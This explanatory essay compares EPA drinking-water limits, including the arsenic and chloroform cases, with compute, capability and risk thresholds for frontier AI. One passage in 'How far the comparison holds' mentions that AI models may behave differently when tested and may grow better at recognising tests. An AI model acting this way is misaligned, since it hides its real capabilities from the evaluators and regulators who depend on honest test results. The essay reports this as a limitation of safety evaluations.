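# Setting enforceable numeric safety thresholds for AI: what drinking-water standards show about limits under scientific uncertainty

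## What a safety threshold is, in drinking water and in AI

A safety threshold is a number, or a described level, at which a rule about some hazard takes effect. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for contaminants in tap water under the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974, often with limited data on how a contaminant affects people and how much of it is in the water. Since about 2023, legislators and AI companies have been writing thresholds for the most capable AI models. The science behind these thresholds is even less settled.

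People can argue about how unsafe a town's water is, for whom, and compared with what. A limit on the concentration of a contaminant settles the matter with a laboratory test. The supplier passes if the result is at or below the limit and fails if it is above. Officials made the judgement about harm when they chose the limit, so an inspector who applies it years later does not have to repeat that judgement.

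This convenience has drawbacks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, points out that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides them at a single point. A case just over the line may be hardly more dangerous than one just under it. The report adds that thresholds favour whatever people can measure, even where the measurement misses part of the risk.

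### Ceilings, triggers and coverage definitions

The word "threshold" covers three legal devices. A ceiling is a level that nobody may lawfully exceed. A trigger is a level at which new duties start, and crossing it is lawful as long as those duties are met. A coverage definition determines who must obey the rule.

Drinking-water law contains all of these types of threshold. The U.S. Code's *Safety of Public Water Systems* (2021), which contains the Safe Drinking Water Act, defines a public water system as one that has at least fifteen service connections or regularly serves at least twenty-five people. This coverage definition excludes a well that supplies a single house. The text also defines a maximum contaminant level as the "maximum permissible level" of a contaminant in the water that reaches users, which makes it a ceiling. EPA also publishes non-binding standards for contaminants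 that spoil the taste, smell or colour of water or that discolour teeth. The fluoride standard is a trigger, because a system may exceed it but must then notify the public.

Writers on AI policy often have only part of this range in mind. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity, such as the computing power used to train a model, with a fixed value and places whoever exceeds that value under more scrutiny. This fits triggers and coverage definitions, as well as several of their examples from other fields. EU law puts extra scrutiny on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, and US air-pollution law requires permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant. But Bommasani and colleagues also list the US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in the accessible parts of children's products.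 That limit is a ceiling, because a toy that exceeds it is illegal rather than just subject to more scrutiny.

A trigger reduces risk only through the duties it imposes, whereas a ceiling restricts conduct by itself. If the duties are light, a developer can exceed the trigger, file the paperwork and continue as before. But a trigger that requires developers to stop until adequate safeguards exist works as a ceiling for any company that cannot build them.

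### The Safe Drinking Water Act in outline

*Regulating Contaminants Under the Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA)* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) describes how Congress has twice rewritten the Act's procedure for choosing contaminants. The original Act ordered EPA to issue interim standards, with enforceable limits, for a list of contaminants that went back to 1962 Public Health Service standards, and left further contaminants to the agency's discretion. By 1985 EPA had dealt with the initial list and few others, and in 1986 Congress set a quota of 83 contaminants within three years and 25 more every three years after that. EPA issued or revised regulations for more than 80. Utilities, state regulators and EPA objected that the schedule was a heavy burden and ignored which contaminants posed the greatest risk. In 1993 a parasite in Milwaukee's public water supply caused an outbreak of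 cryptosporidiosis, an intestinal disease, and Congress began to ask whether the quota had drawn EPA's attention away from microbes.

The 1996 amendments replaced the quota with selection by risk. Every five years, EPA must decide whether to regulate at least five candidate contaminants. It may regulate a contaminant only if it finds that the contaminant may harm health, that it occurs (or probably will) often enough and at high enough levels to matter, and that regulation offers a meaningful chance to reduce the risk. EPA has considered more than 7,500 contaminants since 1996, but by September 2024 it had regulated only 100 in the Act's entire history. The latest six, added in April 2024, were PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals.

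The rules bind public water systems, many of which are tiny. Community systems are those that serve people year-round, and the Congressional Research Service counts 26,577 of them with 500 or fewer users each. These small systems make up more than half of all community systems but serve about 1.4 percent of community-system users. States do most of the enforcement.

For each contaminant it regulates, EPA publishes a health goal (formally the maximum contaminant level goal, or MCLG). This goal is unenforceable and is set at a level at which no known or anticipated harm to health would occur, with an adequate margin of safety. In most cases EPA also sets an enforceable legal limit on the contaminant's concentration (the maximum contaminant level, or MCL), as close to the health goal as is feasible, taking cost into account. Where there is no feasible and reliable way to measure the contaminant,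 EPA instead prescribes a treatment technique, an enforceable procedure or level of performance such as the filtration and disinfection of surface water.

### Frontier AI rules in outline

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that takes a great deal of data and computing power to build and can serve many different applications. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "frontier models" for the most capable of these. That definition is relative, and a statute needs a firmer one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025 (SB 53) uses a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a model falls under the rule. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law.

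This threshold determines which companies the law covers. A company that trains a model above it becomes a "frontier developer" and must publish information about its models and report serious incidents, but training the model breaks no rule. According to the National Law Review, the most demanding duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The European Union's compute threshold is closer to a trigger for extra obligations, and exceeding it is not an offence. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*), which puts it in the more heavily regulated class of models with systemic risk. Providers may contest the classification, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains,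 and the Commission may also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

Companies' own safety frameworks instead use capability thresholds, which are described levels of AI ability that trigger stated safeguards or a halt. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an early example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version paired capability levels with the protections each would require, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Such a trigger can become a ceiling, but the company set this one for itself. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary, and the company has revised it several times, reaching *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* in July 2026.

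SB 53 gives such frameworks some legal force. Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it, and it must describe how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Each developer chooses its own threshold levels and the state holds it to them, whereas EPA sets the limits that water utilities must meet.

To find out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, developers run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The results are seldom as clear-cut as a concentration in parts per billion. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. That threshold is defined in words, without a number. A model meets it if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work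 out how to attack them without a human directing each step. OpenAI had earlier judged only that Astra might reach this level, and concluded that it had after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations. OpenAI could still release the model, but only with stronger safeguards.

Most current AI thresholds trigger duties or determine who has them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois, whose governor signed its law in July 2026, also requires yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). An audit can show whether a company followed its framework, but it does not set a limit that no model may exceed. Moses observes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) that no California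 rule yet sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

The closest proposal to a ceiling came in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text before its later training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises the idea as a commitment by each laboratory not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of that month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Even Pachocki's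 limits would differ from a water limit, because they would lift once developers got better at monitoring, whereas buying better instruments doesn't allow a utility to deliver more arsenic.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

People who set thresholds rarely know how much harm a given level of the hazard causes. For a chemical that does not cause cancer, EPA usually starts with a toxicology or epidemiology study and divides its result by uncertainty factors to leave a margin of safety. AI has no obvious equivalent of that study. Bommasani and colleagues report that experts disagree even about how likely the severe harms are.

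Uncertainty about measurement is a separate problem, since a regulator may know that a substance is dangerous and still lack a reliable test for it. Congress allowed for this by including treatment techniques in the Act's definition of a drinking-water regulation. The problem seems to be growing in AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, for the evaluation group METR) reports that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are also getting harder to measure.

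When EPA decides what treatment is feasible, it has to examine how the technology performs in the field as well as in the laboratory, because a filter that does well in a trial may do worse in a small town's plant. Safeguards on AI models may also work less well in use than in testing. For example, a filter that blocks requests for help with a cyberattack may stop the testers' attempts but miss those of a determined attacker. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess whether their protections are effective.

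A threshold that was right when officials set it can become outdated. EPA must review each drinking-water standard every six years, while California's Department of Technology must reconsider the definition of a frontier model every year. In drinking water, the changes are mostly in knowledge, treatment technology and the list of contaminants, while a given chemical's toxicity stays the same. In AI, the hazard itself changes with each new model. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, describe the resulting "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective rules, and those who wait may leave society exposed to serious risks. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers keep the power to replace the metric as well as update its value.

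### How far the comparison holds

There is some reason to think EPA's experience could be useful for AI. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) scored US federal agencies on five measures, including use of risk assessment and attention to uncertainty, and EPA scored at or above the 95th percentile on all of them. Experts interviewed for the paper noted that many EPA rules, such as those on possible carcinogens, deal with highly uncertain or infrequent risks. This support is modest, because three of the measures count terms in the Code of Federal Regulations, the scores cover all of EPA's work rather than drinking water in particular, and the paper offers its results as candidates for study, not as models to copy. Applying lessons from water to AI is therefore still an inference, and two differences weaken it. First, an AI model may behave differently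 when it is tested, whereas arsenic behaves the same way in a sampling bottle as in a kitchen tap. Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), expects "further increases in evaluation and training awareness", which would make models better at recognising tests. Second, harms from contaminants recur often enough to be counted, and the Act relies on this in its test of whether a contaminant occurs "with a frequency and at levels of public health concern". SB 53 is concerned with single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and there is no long record of such incidents from which to estimate a rate.

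## How a health goal becomes a legal limit in drinking water

Congress gave EPA a fixed sequence for turning uncertain evidence of harm into an enforceable number. Under section 1412(b) of the Safe Drinking Water Act (*National drinking water regulations* in the U.S. Code), EPA decides whether to regulate a contaminant, then what level would be safe, then what level utilities must meet. It must set the safe level without considering cost, then take cost into account when it sets the level for utilities. EPA publishes both numbers, so anyone can see how far apart they are and ask why.

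### Deciding whether to regulate

EPA must make three findings before it regulates a contaminant, and none requires proof of harm. The first is that the contaminant "may" harm health, and the second is that there is at least a "substantial likelihood" of it occurring in drinking water. The third is that regulation would help, which the Act leaves to the "sole judgment" of EPA's Administrator. People who disagree with a decision not to regulate can challenge it in court.

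After deciding to regulate a contaminant, EPA has 24 months to propose a goal and a rule and another 18 to finish them, and utilities normally have three years to comply. A contaminant can therefore go without a federal limit in force for six and a half years after that decision, or for more than nine if EPA grants every extension. For urgent threats, Congress lets EPA act sooner by issuing an interim rule before it has weighed costs against benefits, as long as it publishes that analysis within three years.

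### Calculating the goal

For a chemical that does not cause cancer, toxicologists assume that the body can tolerate some dose without harm. EPA starts from the highest dose that had no harmful effect in a study and works down:

goal = (no-effect dose ÷ uncertainty factors) × body weight ÷ water drunk per day × share of exposure that comes from water

Suppose a hypothetical chemical caused no ill effects in rats at 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight per day. Dividing by a combined uncertainty factor of 1,000 gives a safe dose of 0.001 milligrams per kilogram per day, or 0.07 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram adult. If the adult drinks 2 litres of water a day and takes in the chemical from nowhere else, the water can contain up to 35 micrograms per litre. If EPA allots only 20 percent of the safe dose to water, to allow for possible exposure through food and air, the goal falls to 7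 micrograms per litre.

Each factor of ten covers a different gap in knowledge. One is there because people may be more sensitive than the animals in the study. Another allows for differences among people, since an infant or someone with liver disease may react to a dose that a healthy adult tolerates. The remaining factor in this example covers a weakness in the data, such as a study that lasted only a few months or a lack of tests for harm to a fetus. The factor for animals is unnecessary when there are good human data, and further weaknesses in the data call for additional factors.

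These factors of ten are conventions. No experiment shows that people are ten times as sensitive as rats to a chemical tested only on rats, and the true ratio may be much smaller or larger. Yet these factors affect the result more than most laboratory measurements do. If a better study let EPA drop one of them, the goal in the example would rise from 7 to 70 micrograms per litre, even though the chemical's toxicity had not changed. A company that wants a looser goal therefore has a reason to fund research.

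The assumptions about the person drinking the water also combine data with caution. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations; Arsenic and Clarifications to Compliance* (2001), the notice that set the present arsenic limit, treats 2 litres a day as a high-end figure. In a survey of 15,303 people, average tap-water consumption was about 1 litre a day, and roughly nine people in ten drank 2 litres or less. But small children drink more per kilogram of body weight than adults, so the 2-litre figure is not cautious for everyone.

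### Why carcinogens usually get a goal of zero

EPA assumes by default that any dose of a carcinogen carries some risk. Researchers can usually observe extra cancers only at high doses, so EPA draws a straight line from those observations down to a dose of zero. The scientific basis is that genetic changes cause cancer and many carcinogens produce them by reacting directly with DNA. EPA acknowledges that the straight line is also a policy, meant to avoid underestimating risk and to treat chemicals consistently. If the line is right, zero is the only level with no anticipated harm.

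The goal also depends on how strong the evidence is that a compound causes cancer. In a rule on eight volatile organic compounds, EPA set goals of zero for five known or probable carcinogens and a goal above zero for a compound it considered only a possible carcinogen, according to a case record on vLex. Industry has challenged zero goals in court several times and has not always won. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a zero goal for perc, a dry-cleaning solvent, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *International Fabricare Inst. v. EPA*.

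The same court faced a harder question with chloroform, which forms when utilities disinfect water with chlorine. In 1994 EPA proposed a goal of zero because it had no data pointing to a safe threshold. A panel of experts later concluded that chloroform causes tumours indirectly. A high dose kills cells, other cells multiply to replace them, and this sustained growth can lead to cancer. Doses too low to damage cells should therefore not cause cancer.

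In March 1998 EPA agreed. It used the cancer evidence to calculate a goal of 600 parts per billion (about 600 micrograms per litre of water), which included a 1,000-fold margin below the dose that animal studies suggested was safe. It then halved the goal to 300 because liver damage could occur at lower doses. But in December it set the final goal at zero.

The Chlorine Chemistry Council, an industry association, sued. The opinion in Environmental Law Reporter's *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000) was based on EPA's duty to use "the best available, peer-reviewed science". EPA argued that before abandoning a long-held policy, it wanted its Science Advisory Board to examine the question, which the Board could not finish doing by the legal deadline. The judges replied that future evidence might always contradict present evidence, so that possibility did not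 excuse EPA from acting on the evidence it had.

EPA also cited real uncertainty about how much of people's chloroform exposure comes from drinking water. Assuming a share of 20 percent instead of 80 would have lowered the goal from 300 to 70. The court accepted that this uncertainty might justify choosing 70, the strictest figure in the range, but not a figure outside it.

Health goals are unenforceable, but they can influence how thoroughly companies must clean up hazardous-waste sites, so the industry had money at stake. EPA had set cleanup levels for chloroform as low as 6 parts per billion, on the assumption that any dose carries some risk. The court struck down the zero goal, and EPA removed it from its regulations. The enforceable limit, which covers chloroform and three related by-products together, did not change.

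This ruling prevents EPA from keeping a cautious default that EPA itself believes the evidence has refuted, but leaves it free to use the default where evidence is missing. EPA did so less than a year later in its arsenic rule. Arsenic does not appear to react directly with DNA, and expert panels thought that at low doses its risk might well fall faster than a straight line would predict. But nobody knew how arsenic causes cancer, so EPA could not tell which of many possible curves was right, and it kept a goal of zero. The Science Advisory Board and the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, agreed that there was no scientific basis for an alternative. To displace the default, then, an industry has to show how the chemical causes cancer, rather than only cast doubt on the straight line.

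### From the goal to the limit

The legal limit must be as close to the health goal as is feasible, and feasibility is judged by the cost to large utilities. According to a 1974 House committee report quoted by the Congressional Research Service, a standard should be one that large metropolitan systems with relatively clean source water can meet. A treatment can therefore be legally feasible even if a village cannot afford it.

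EPA's duty to consider how treatments perform in the field affected its recommendation on using ion exchange to remove arsenic. In ion exchange, water passes through a resin that can capture 95 percent of the arsenic. But the resin captures sulfate more readily than arsenic, so in sulfate-rich water it fills up quickly and operators have to flush it with salt more often. Flushing leaves an arsenic-laden brine that the utility must dispose of. The proposed rule had suggested that ion exchange might be practical up to about 120 milligrams of sulfate per litre, but after many comments about the brine, EPA recommended it only up to 50. The recommendation does not bind utilities, which may use any method that meets the arsenic limit.

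Since 1996, EPA has been able to set a limit other than the feasible level for two reasons. If treating one contaminant would increase the risk from others, EPA may choose the level that minimises overall risk. It may also depart from the feasible level because of cost, under paragraph (b)(6).

To use (b)(6), EPA must publish an analysis of the costs and benefits of the feasible limit and each alternative with the proposed rule. The analysis must include benefits that can't be quantified, effects on groups such as infants and pregnant women, and the added costs and benefits of moving from each candidate limit to the next. EPA must also disclose, as far as practicable, its expected, upper and lower estimates of risk, every significant uncertainty, and the studies that would help resolve it. It must list both the peer-reviewed work that supports its estimates and the work that fails to support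 them.

If the benefits of the feasible limit would not justify the costs, EPA may set a weaker one, but is not required to. The weaker limit must reduce the health risk as far as possible at a cost that the benefits justify. Congress barred EPA from using this power if the benefits to customers of large systems, and of any others that are unlikely to qualify for a variance (permission to meet a weaker standard), would justify those systems' costs. High costs in small towns alone are therefore usually not enough to allow a weaker limit. EPA also may not use the power to weaken controls on *Cryptosporidium*, the parasite behind the Milwaukee outbreak.

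Courts may overturn EPA's judgement about costs and benefits only if it is "arbitrary and capricious", which is hard to prove. EPA first used its power to base a limit on that judgement in December 2000, for uranium. Municipal utilities and trade associations challenged the rule, which also covered radium, arguing that EPA had mishandled the cost-benefit analysis and the science. The D.C. Circuit (2003) held that EPA had used the best available science and did not have to do a cost-benefit analysis for pre-1986 limits that it had left unchanged.

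### The evidence on arsenic

Arsenic was the second contaminant for which EPA used (b)(6). The old limit of 50 micrograms per litre dated from 1942. In 1996 Congress ordered EPA to propose a new one by January 2000 and authorised $2.5 million a year for research to reduce the uncertainty about the effects of low doses.

EPA also asked the National Research Council to review the evidence. In 1999 the Council's committee estimated that lifelong exposure at the old limit gave men a bladder cancer risk of 1 to 1.5 in 1,000, and that the risk of all cancers combined could be around 1 in 100. Two of the 16 members would not accept the 1-in-100 figure without further analysis of lung cancer, according to the National Academies. The committee called for a lower limit as promptly as possible.

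The rule that followed rested mainly on extrapolation from Taiwanese data, as the National Research Council's *Arsenic in Drinking Water* (2001) explains. Researchers had studied 42 villages in Taiwan, some with very high levels of arsenic in their wells. They had measurements from the wells and good records of cancer deaths, but did not know which well each person drank from, so they assigned everyone in a village the median arsenic concentration of its wells. EPA could not use animal studies instead, because the way laboratory animals respond to arsenic does not help predict cancer in humans.

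The villagers also had a different diet from Americans. They ate a lot of rice and sweet potatoes, which absorb cooking water, and took in about 50 micrograms of arsenic a day from food, compared with about 10 in the United States. Their diet was also low in selenium, and selenium deficiency itself raises the risk of cancer. Both differences suggest that the risk to Americans is lower than estimates based on the Taiwan data.

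In a Utah study, residents of seven communities with median arsenic levels of 14 to 166 micrograms per litre had less bladder and lung cancer than the state as a whole. The comparison was poor because the residents studied were all members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and smoked little. When EPA instead compared residents with high and low exposure, it detected no effect of arsenic, but the study lacked the statistical power to rule out the effect that the Taiwan data predicted.

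The risk estimated from the Taiwan data depended on the statistical model. EPA relied on Morales and colleagues (2000), who had fitted ten models, with and without a comparison population from elsewhere in Taiwan. Most of the models that included the comparison population implied a higher risk at low doses than a straight line would. EPA left that population out, arguing that no biological evidence supported such a curve and that city dwellers differed from poor villagers in many ways besides arsenic exposure.

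### Choosing among 3, 5, 10 and 20

EPA found that 3 micrograms per litre was feasible, since laboratories could measure that little arsenic and large utilities could remove the rest. Nevertheless, in June 2000 it proposed a limit of 5, and asked for comments on 3, 10 and 20. The final rule, in January 2001, set the limit at 10. EPA estimated the annual effects of each option in 1999 dollars:

| Limit (micrograms per litre) | Annual cost ($ million) | Annual quantified benefit ($ million) | Bladder and lung cancers avoided per year | Average cancer risk remaining among people exposed (per 10,000) |
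|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 698–792 | 214–491 | 57–138 | 0.1–1.3 |
| 5 | 415–472 | 191–356 | 51–100 | 0.3–2.0 |
| 10 | 180–206 | 140–198 | 37–56 | 0.6–3.0 |
| 20 | 67–77 | 66–75 | 19–20 | 1.1–3.9 |

The cost ranges reflect two discount rates. The other ranges mostly reflect low and high estimates of risk, and the low estimates account for the arsenic in the villagers' food and cooking water. EPA valued each death avoided at $6.1 million. It valued each non-fatal cancer avoided at $607,000, an estimate of what people would pay to avoid chronic bronchitis, because it had no such estimate for non-fatal cancer.

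On these assumptions, the costs of a limit of 3 or 5 exceed even the highest quantified benefits, so the case against both is clear. It is much less clear that 10 is better than 20. At a limit of 10, the benefits exceed the costs only with the high risk estimate and the lower discount rate. With the low risk estimate and the same discount rate, the costs of a limit of 10 exceed the benefits by about $41 million a year, while a limit of 20 nearly breaks even.

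EPA chose 10 because it was more protective than 20 and had a similar ratio of benefits to costs. It also cited harms it had not been able to quantify, including skin cancer and heart disease. EPA could rely on these harms because the Act does not require the monetary benefits to equal the costs. But the figures were compatible with either limit, so the choice of 10 over 20 was largely a judgement.

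EPA said it had not kept to its proposed limit of 5 because of the costs and because the risk estimates were probably too high. It published only a range for the risk, saying the uncertainties were too great to give a single best estimate. It also said the remaining risk at 10 fell within its usual target of 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, but most of its own range for that limit, 0.6 to 3 in 10,000, is above the target.

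### Suspension and reaffirmation

The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 22 January 2001, two days after George W. Bush became president. In March EPA delayed it by 60 days. In May EPA postponed it again, to February 2002, for a review, and in July it reopened the choice of limit and invited comments on a range of options. The delay did not immediately expose anyone to more arsenic because, as EPA (2001) noted, the old limit of 50 would have applied until the compliance date in 2006 anyway.

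Three expert panels reviewed the science, the costs and the benefits, according to EPA. The science panel, from the National Research Council, concluded that people who drank water with 3 parts per billion of arsenic every day had about a 1 in 1,000 extra lifetime risk of bladder or lung cancer. According to EHS Today's *Study Shows Bigger Risk From Arsenic in Drinking Water*, the panel put the extra risk at about 1.5 in 1,000 at 5 parts per billion, more than 3 in 1,000 at 10, and close to 7 in 1,000 at 20.

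These risks are far higher than those in EPA's table, although the two are not directly comparable. The Council estimated the risk to someone who drinks water with a given arsenic concentration every day, while EPA averaged the risk over everyone exposed after utilities had installed treatment. WaterWorld's *National Academies study confirms cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water* also reports lower estimates, with a risk of more than 1 in 1,000 at 10 parts per billion, which still exceeded what EPA had assumed.

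WaterWorld reports that the committee calculated that an extra bladder-cancer risk of 45 in 10,000 would make up only 13 percent of American men's total risk of the disease. An effect of that size is hard to detect statistically in U.S. cancer counts, so a limit could be badly wrong without anyone noticing from the death records.

On 31 October 2001 EPA announced that it would not postpone the rule further, according to its later account of the review. The review, which might have led to a weaker limit, had instead found a greater danger, but EPA kept the limit at 10 rather than tightening it. By the Council's higher figures, a person who drinks water at the limit every day has a lifetime risk at least 30 times the top of EPA's usual target range.

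### Whether cost should weaken a health limit

One objection to basing limits on cost-benefit analysis is that it tends to leave out harms without a price. EPA linked arsenic to about a dozen kinds of illness but put a monetary value on only two, bladder and lung cancer. It acknowledged that including more of them might raise the estimated benefits significantly. A moral objection is that customers cannot easily avoid their tap water, yet a cost test allows EPA to leave in it a cancer risk that utilities could feasibly remove. The Science Advisory Board's panel on the economics of the rule noted that efficiency is not the only proper criterion for social decisions.

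Supporters of the cost test can reply that the same customers pay for the treatment. EPA expected the limit of 10 to cost the average affected household about $32 a year, but $327 in systems with fewer than 100 users. Each further tightening would also have avoided fewer cancers per dollar. By EPA's figures, going from 10 to 5 would have cost another $234 million a year and avoided 14 to 45 more cancers, or roughly $5 million to $17 million for each. Going from 5 to 3 would have cost between $7 million and $46 million per cancer. The Congressional Research Service reports that a House committee had already found problems with the 1986 quota, under which regulators paid little attention to such comparisons. The quota had raised costs, particularly for small systems, without a matching improvement in health.

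A more technical objection is that the answer depends on assumptions that reasonable economists dispute. Cancer may appear decades after exposure, and the Science Advisory Board recommended discounting the benefits for that delay. EPA did so only in a side calculation, because nobody knew how long the delay was. With a delay of 20 years, the value of deaths avoided at a limit of 10 fell from $130–182 million a year to as little as $34–48 million. But EPA also cited one study suggesting that people's dread of cancer might justify doubling the value of each death avoided. These choices can reverse the result. Even a limit of 20 costs more than its quantified benefits if the delay is 20 years, while the benefits of even the feasible limit of 3 exceed its costs with the doubled value and the high risk estimate.

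Dropping the cost test would not remove such judgements, because EPA already considers cost when it decides what is feasible. Publishing the analysis at least lets others challenge the judgement. Many commenters on the arsenic rule cited a study by Frey and colleagues (2000), which estimated that a limit of 10 micrograms per litre would cost $605 million a year, more than three times EPA's estimate. EPA replied that the study had assumed water flows two to four times too high for most system sizes and had apparently counted some equipment twice. But EPA also accepted part of the criticism and changed its assumptions about which treatments utilities would choose.

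## How tolerated harm becomes a capability threshold in AI

EPA could convert a cancer risk into micrograms of arsenic per litre because it had an estimate, however disputed, of how the risk rises with the dose. AI developers have no such estimate. They can test whether a model gives useful advice on growing a pathogen, but the test does not measure how likely anyone is to die because of that advice. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed a way to connect a model's capabilities to the likelihood of harm.

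Deriving a capability threshold starts with a risk threshold, which limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be over a given period. Regulators in other industries use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

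### From a tolerated risk to a capability

After setting the tolerated risk, the regulator or company builds a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI system's abilities to the harm. It then looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the tolerated amount unless the developer added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold. The developer can then test each new model against this threshold without estimating the number of deaths each time.

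How strict the number should be depends on which harms it counts and over what period. US regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total allowed risk almost unchanged. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit AI companies' yearly planning, but note that a plot to build a biological weapon may take several years and so fall outside it.

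Modellers have since tried to quantify these paths. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Murray and colleagues (2025) that splits a scenario into the frequency of attempts, the chance of completing each step and the size of the harm. Historical data supply the starting values. Experts then estimate how much a model with a given score on a standard test would change each value, and a simulation combines their estimates.

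Converting a test score into a probability is the weakest part of the method, because it relies on expert judgement about events that have rarely or never happened. Jackson and colleagues add that most current models assume the quantities are independent, which is rarely justified. The work of checking that assumption grows quickly, from ten pairs for five quantities to forty-five pairs for ten.

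### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator tolerates a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that someone causes a mass-casualty event by a particular route. Without AI, there are 50 attempts a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success. The yearly risk is therefore about 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000, half of what the regulator tolerates. If AI does not change the number of attempts, it can double the success rate before the risk reaches the regulator's limit. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model would cause that doubling.

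The answer changes greatly with the number of attempts:

| Attempts per year | Yearly risk without AI | Permitted multiple of the success rate, if total risk may not exceed 1 in 10,000 | Permitted multiple, if AI may add no more than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 200,000 | 20 | 21 |
| 50 | 1 in 20,000 | 2 | 3 |
| 500 | 1 in 2,000 | None: the risk is already five times the limit | 1.2 |

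No laboratory could directly measure a doubling of a one-in-a-million chance, because that would take millions of trials. Evaluators have to test separate stages instead. A biological attack, for instance, has five: coming up with the idea, acquiring the material, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. If a model raised the chance of success at each stage by 15 percent, the overall chance would double. With only 5 attempts a year, the model could raise the chance at each stage by about 82 percent before reaching the limit.

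The same calculation can include safeguards. In the 50-attempt case, a model that multiplied the success rate by ten would be far over the threshold. But if safeguards kept its help from eight out of nine attempts, the average success rate would only double, which is the most the threshold permits. AI may also encourage more people to try. If it raised the number of attempts by half, the permitted multiple would fall from 2 to about 1.3.

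The number of attempts is hard to determine. Failed plots may never become public, and Koessler and colleagues point out that governments hold the intelligence on malicious actors while companies know what their models can do. A regulator who knew only that there were between 5 and 500 attempts a year could not tell whether to allow a twentyfold increase or none. In EPA's formula for a health goal, a tenfold error in the safe dose produces a tenfold error in the goal, but a tenfold error in the number of attempts can turn a permissive rule into a prohibition.

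Adding a safety margin makes the problem worse. If the regulator copied one of EPA's uncertainty factors and divided the tolerance by ten, the new limit would let AI double the success rate at 5 attempts a year but allow no increase at 50. EPA can always require less of a chemical in the water, but an AI developer cannot remove attempts people would have made anyway.

A law that banned models from more than doubling an attacker's chances would depend on an unstated estimate of how many attackers there are. If intelligence agencies later revised that estimate, the legal limit would be wrong, and people outside government might not know. It would be safer to write the tolerated risk into the law and let a regulator update the capability threshold as estimates change.

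Another option is to limit only the risk that AI adds, as in the table's last column. This always permits some added risk, but at 500 attempts a year the total risk could rise to 6 in 10,000. If the law gave each developer a separate allowance, the total could rise much further.

### Arguments over risk thresholds

The main advantage of a risk threshold is that it concerns the harm itself. A company that sets capability thresholds without one may unknowingly restrict a harmless ability or accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Expressing both risks in expected deaths or dollar losses would reveal the difference. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates could do this without a threshold.

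Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company that has spent heavily on a model to act on its strong incentive to conclude that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. A risk threshold leaves the choice of safeguards to developers, which gives them an incentive to find cheaper and better ones and avoids locking in methods that may soon be outdated.

A company that cannot change the limit may be tempted to lower its risk estimate instead, which is easy to do when the estimate is uncertain. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the figures or require outside assessors. They also suggest having each assessor estimate only one stage of an attack, which would make it harder for any one person to skew the result.

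A key objection is that the risk estimates are unreliable, because there have been few incidents to learn from, the worst harms are rare, and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. Critics also object that a general-purpose technology has too many uses for anyone to foresee or for its maker to be held responsible for. The reply is that courts face the same difficulty when they decide which consequences a person is responsible for, and that a regulator can likewise specify which effects count.

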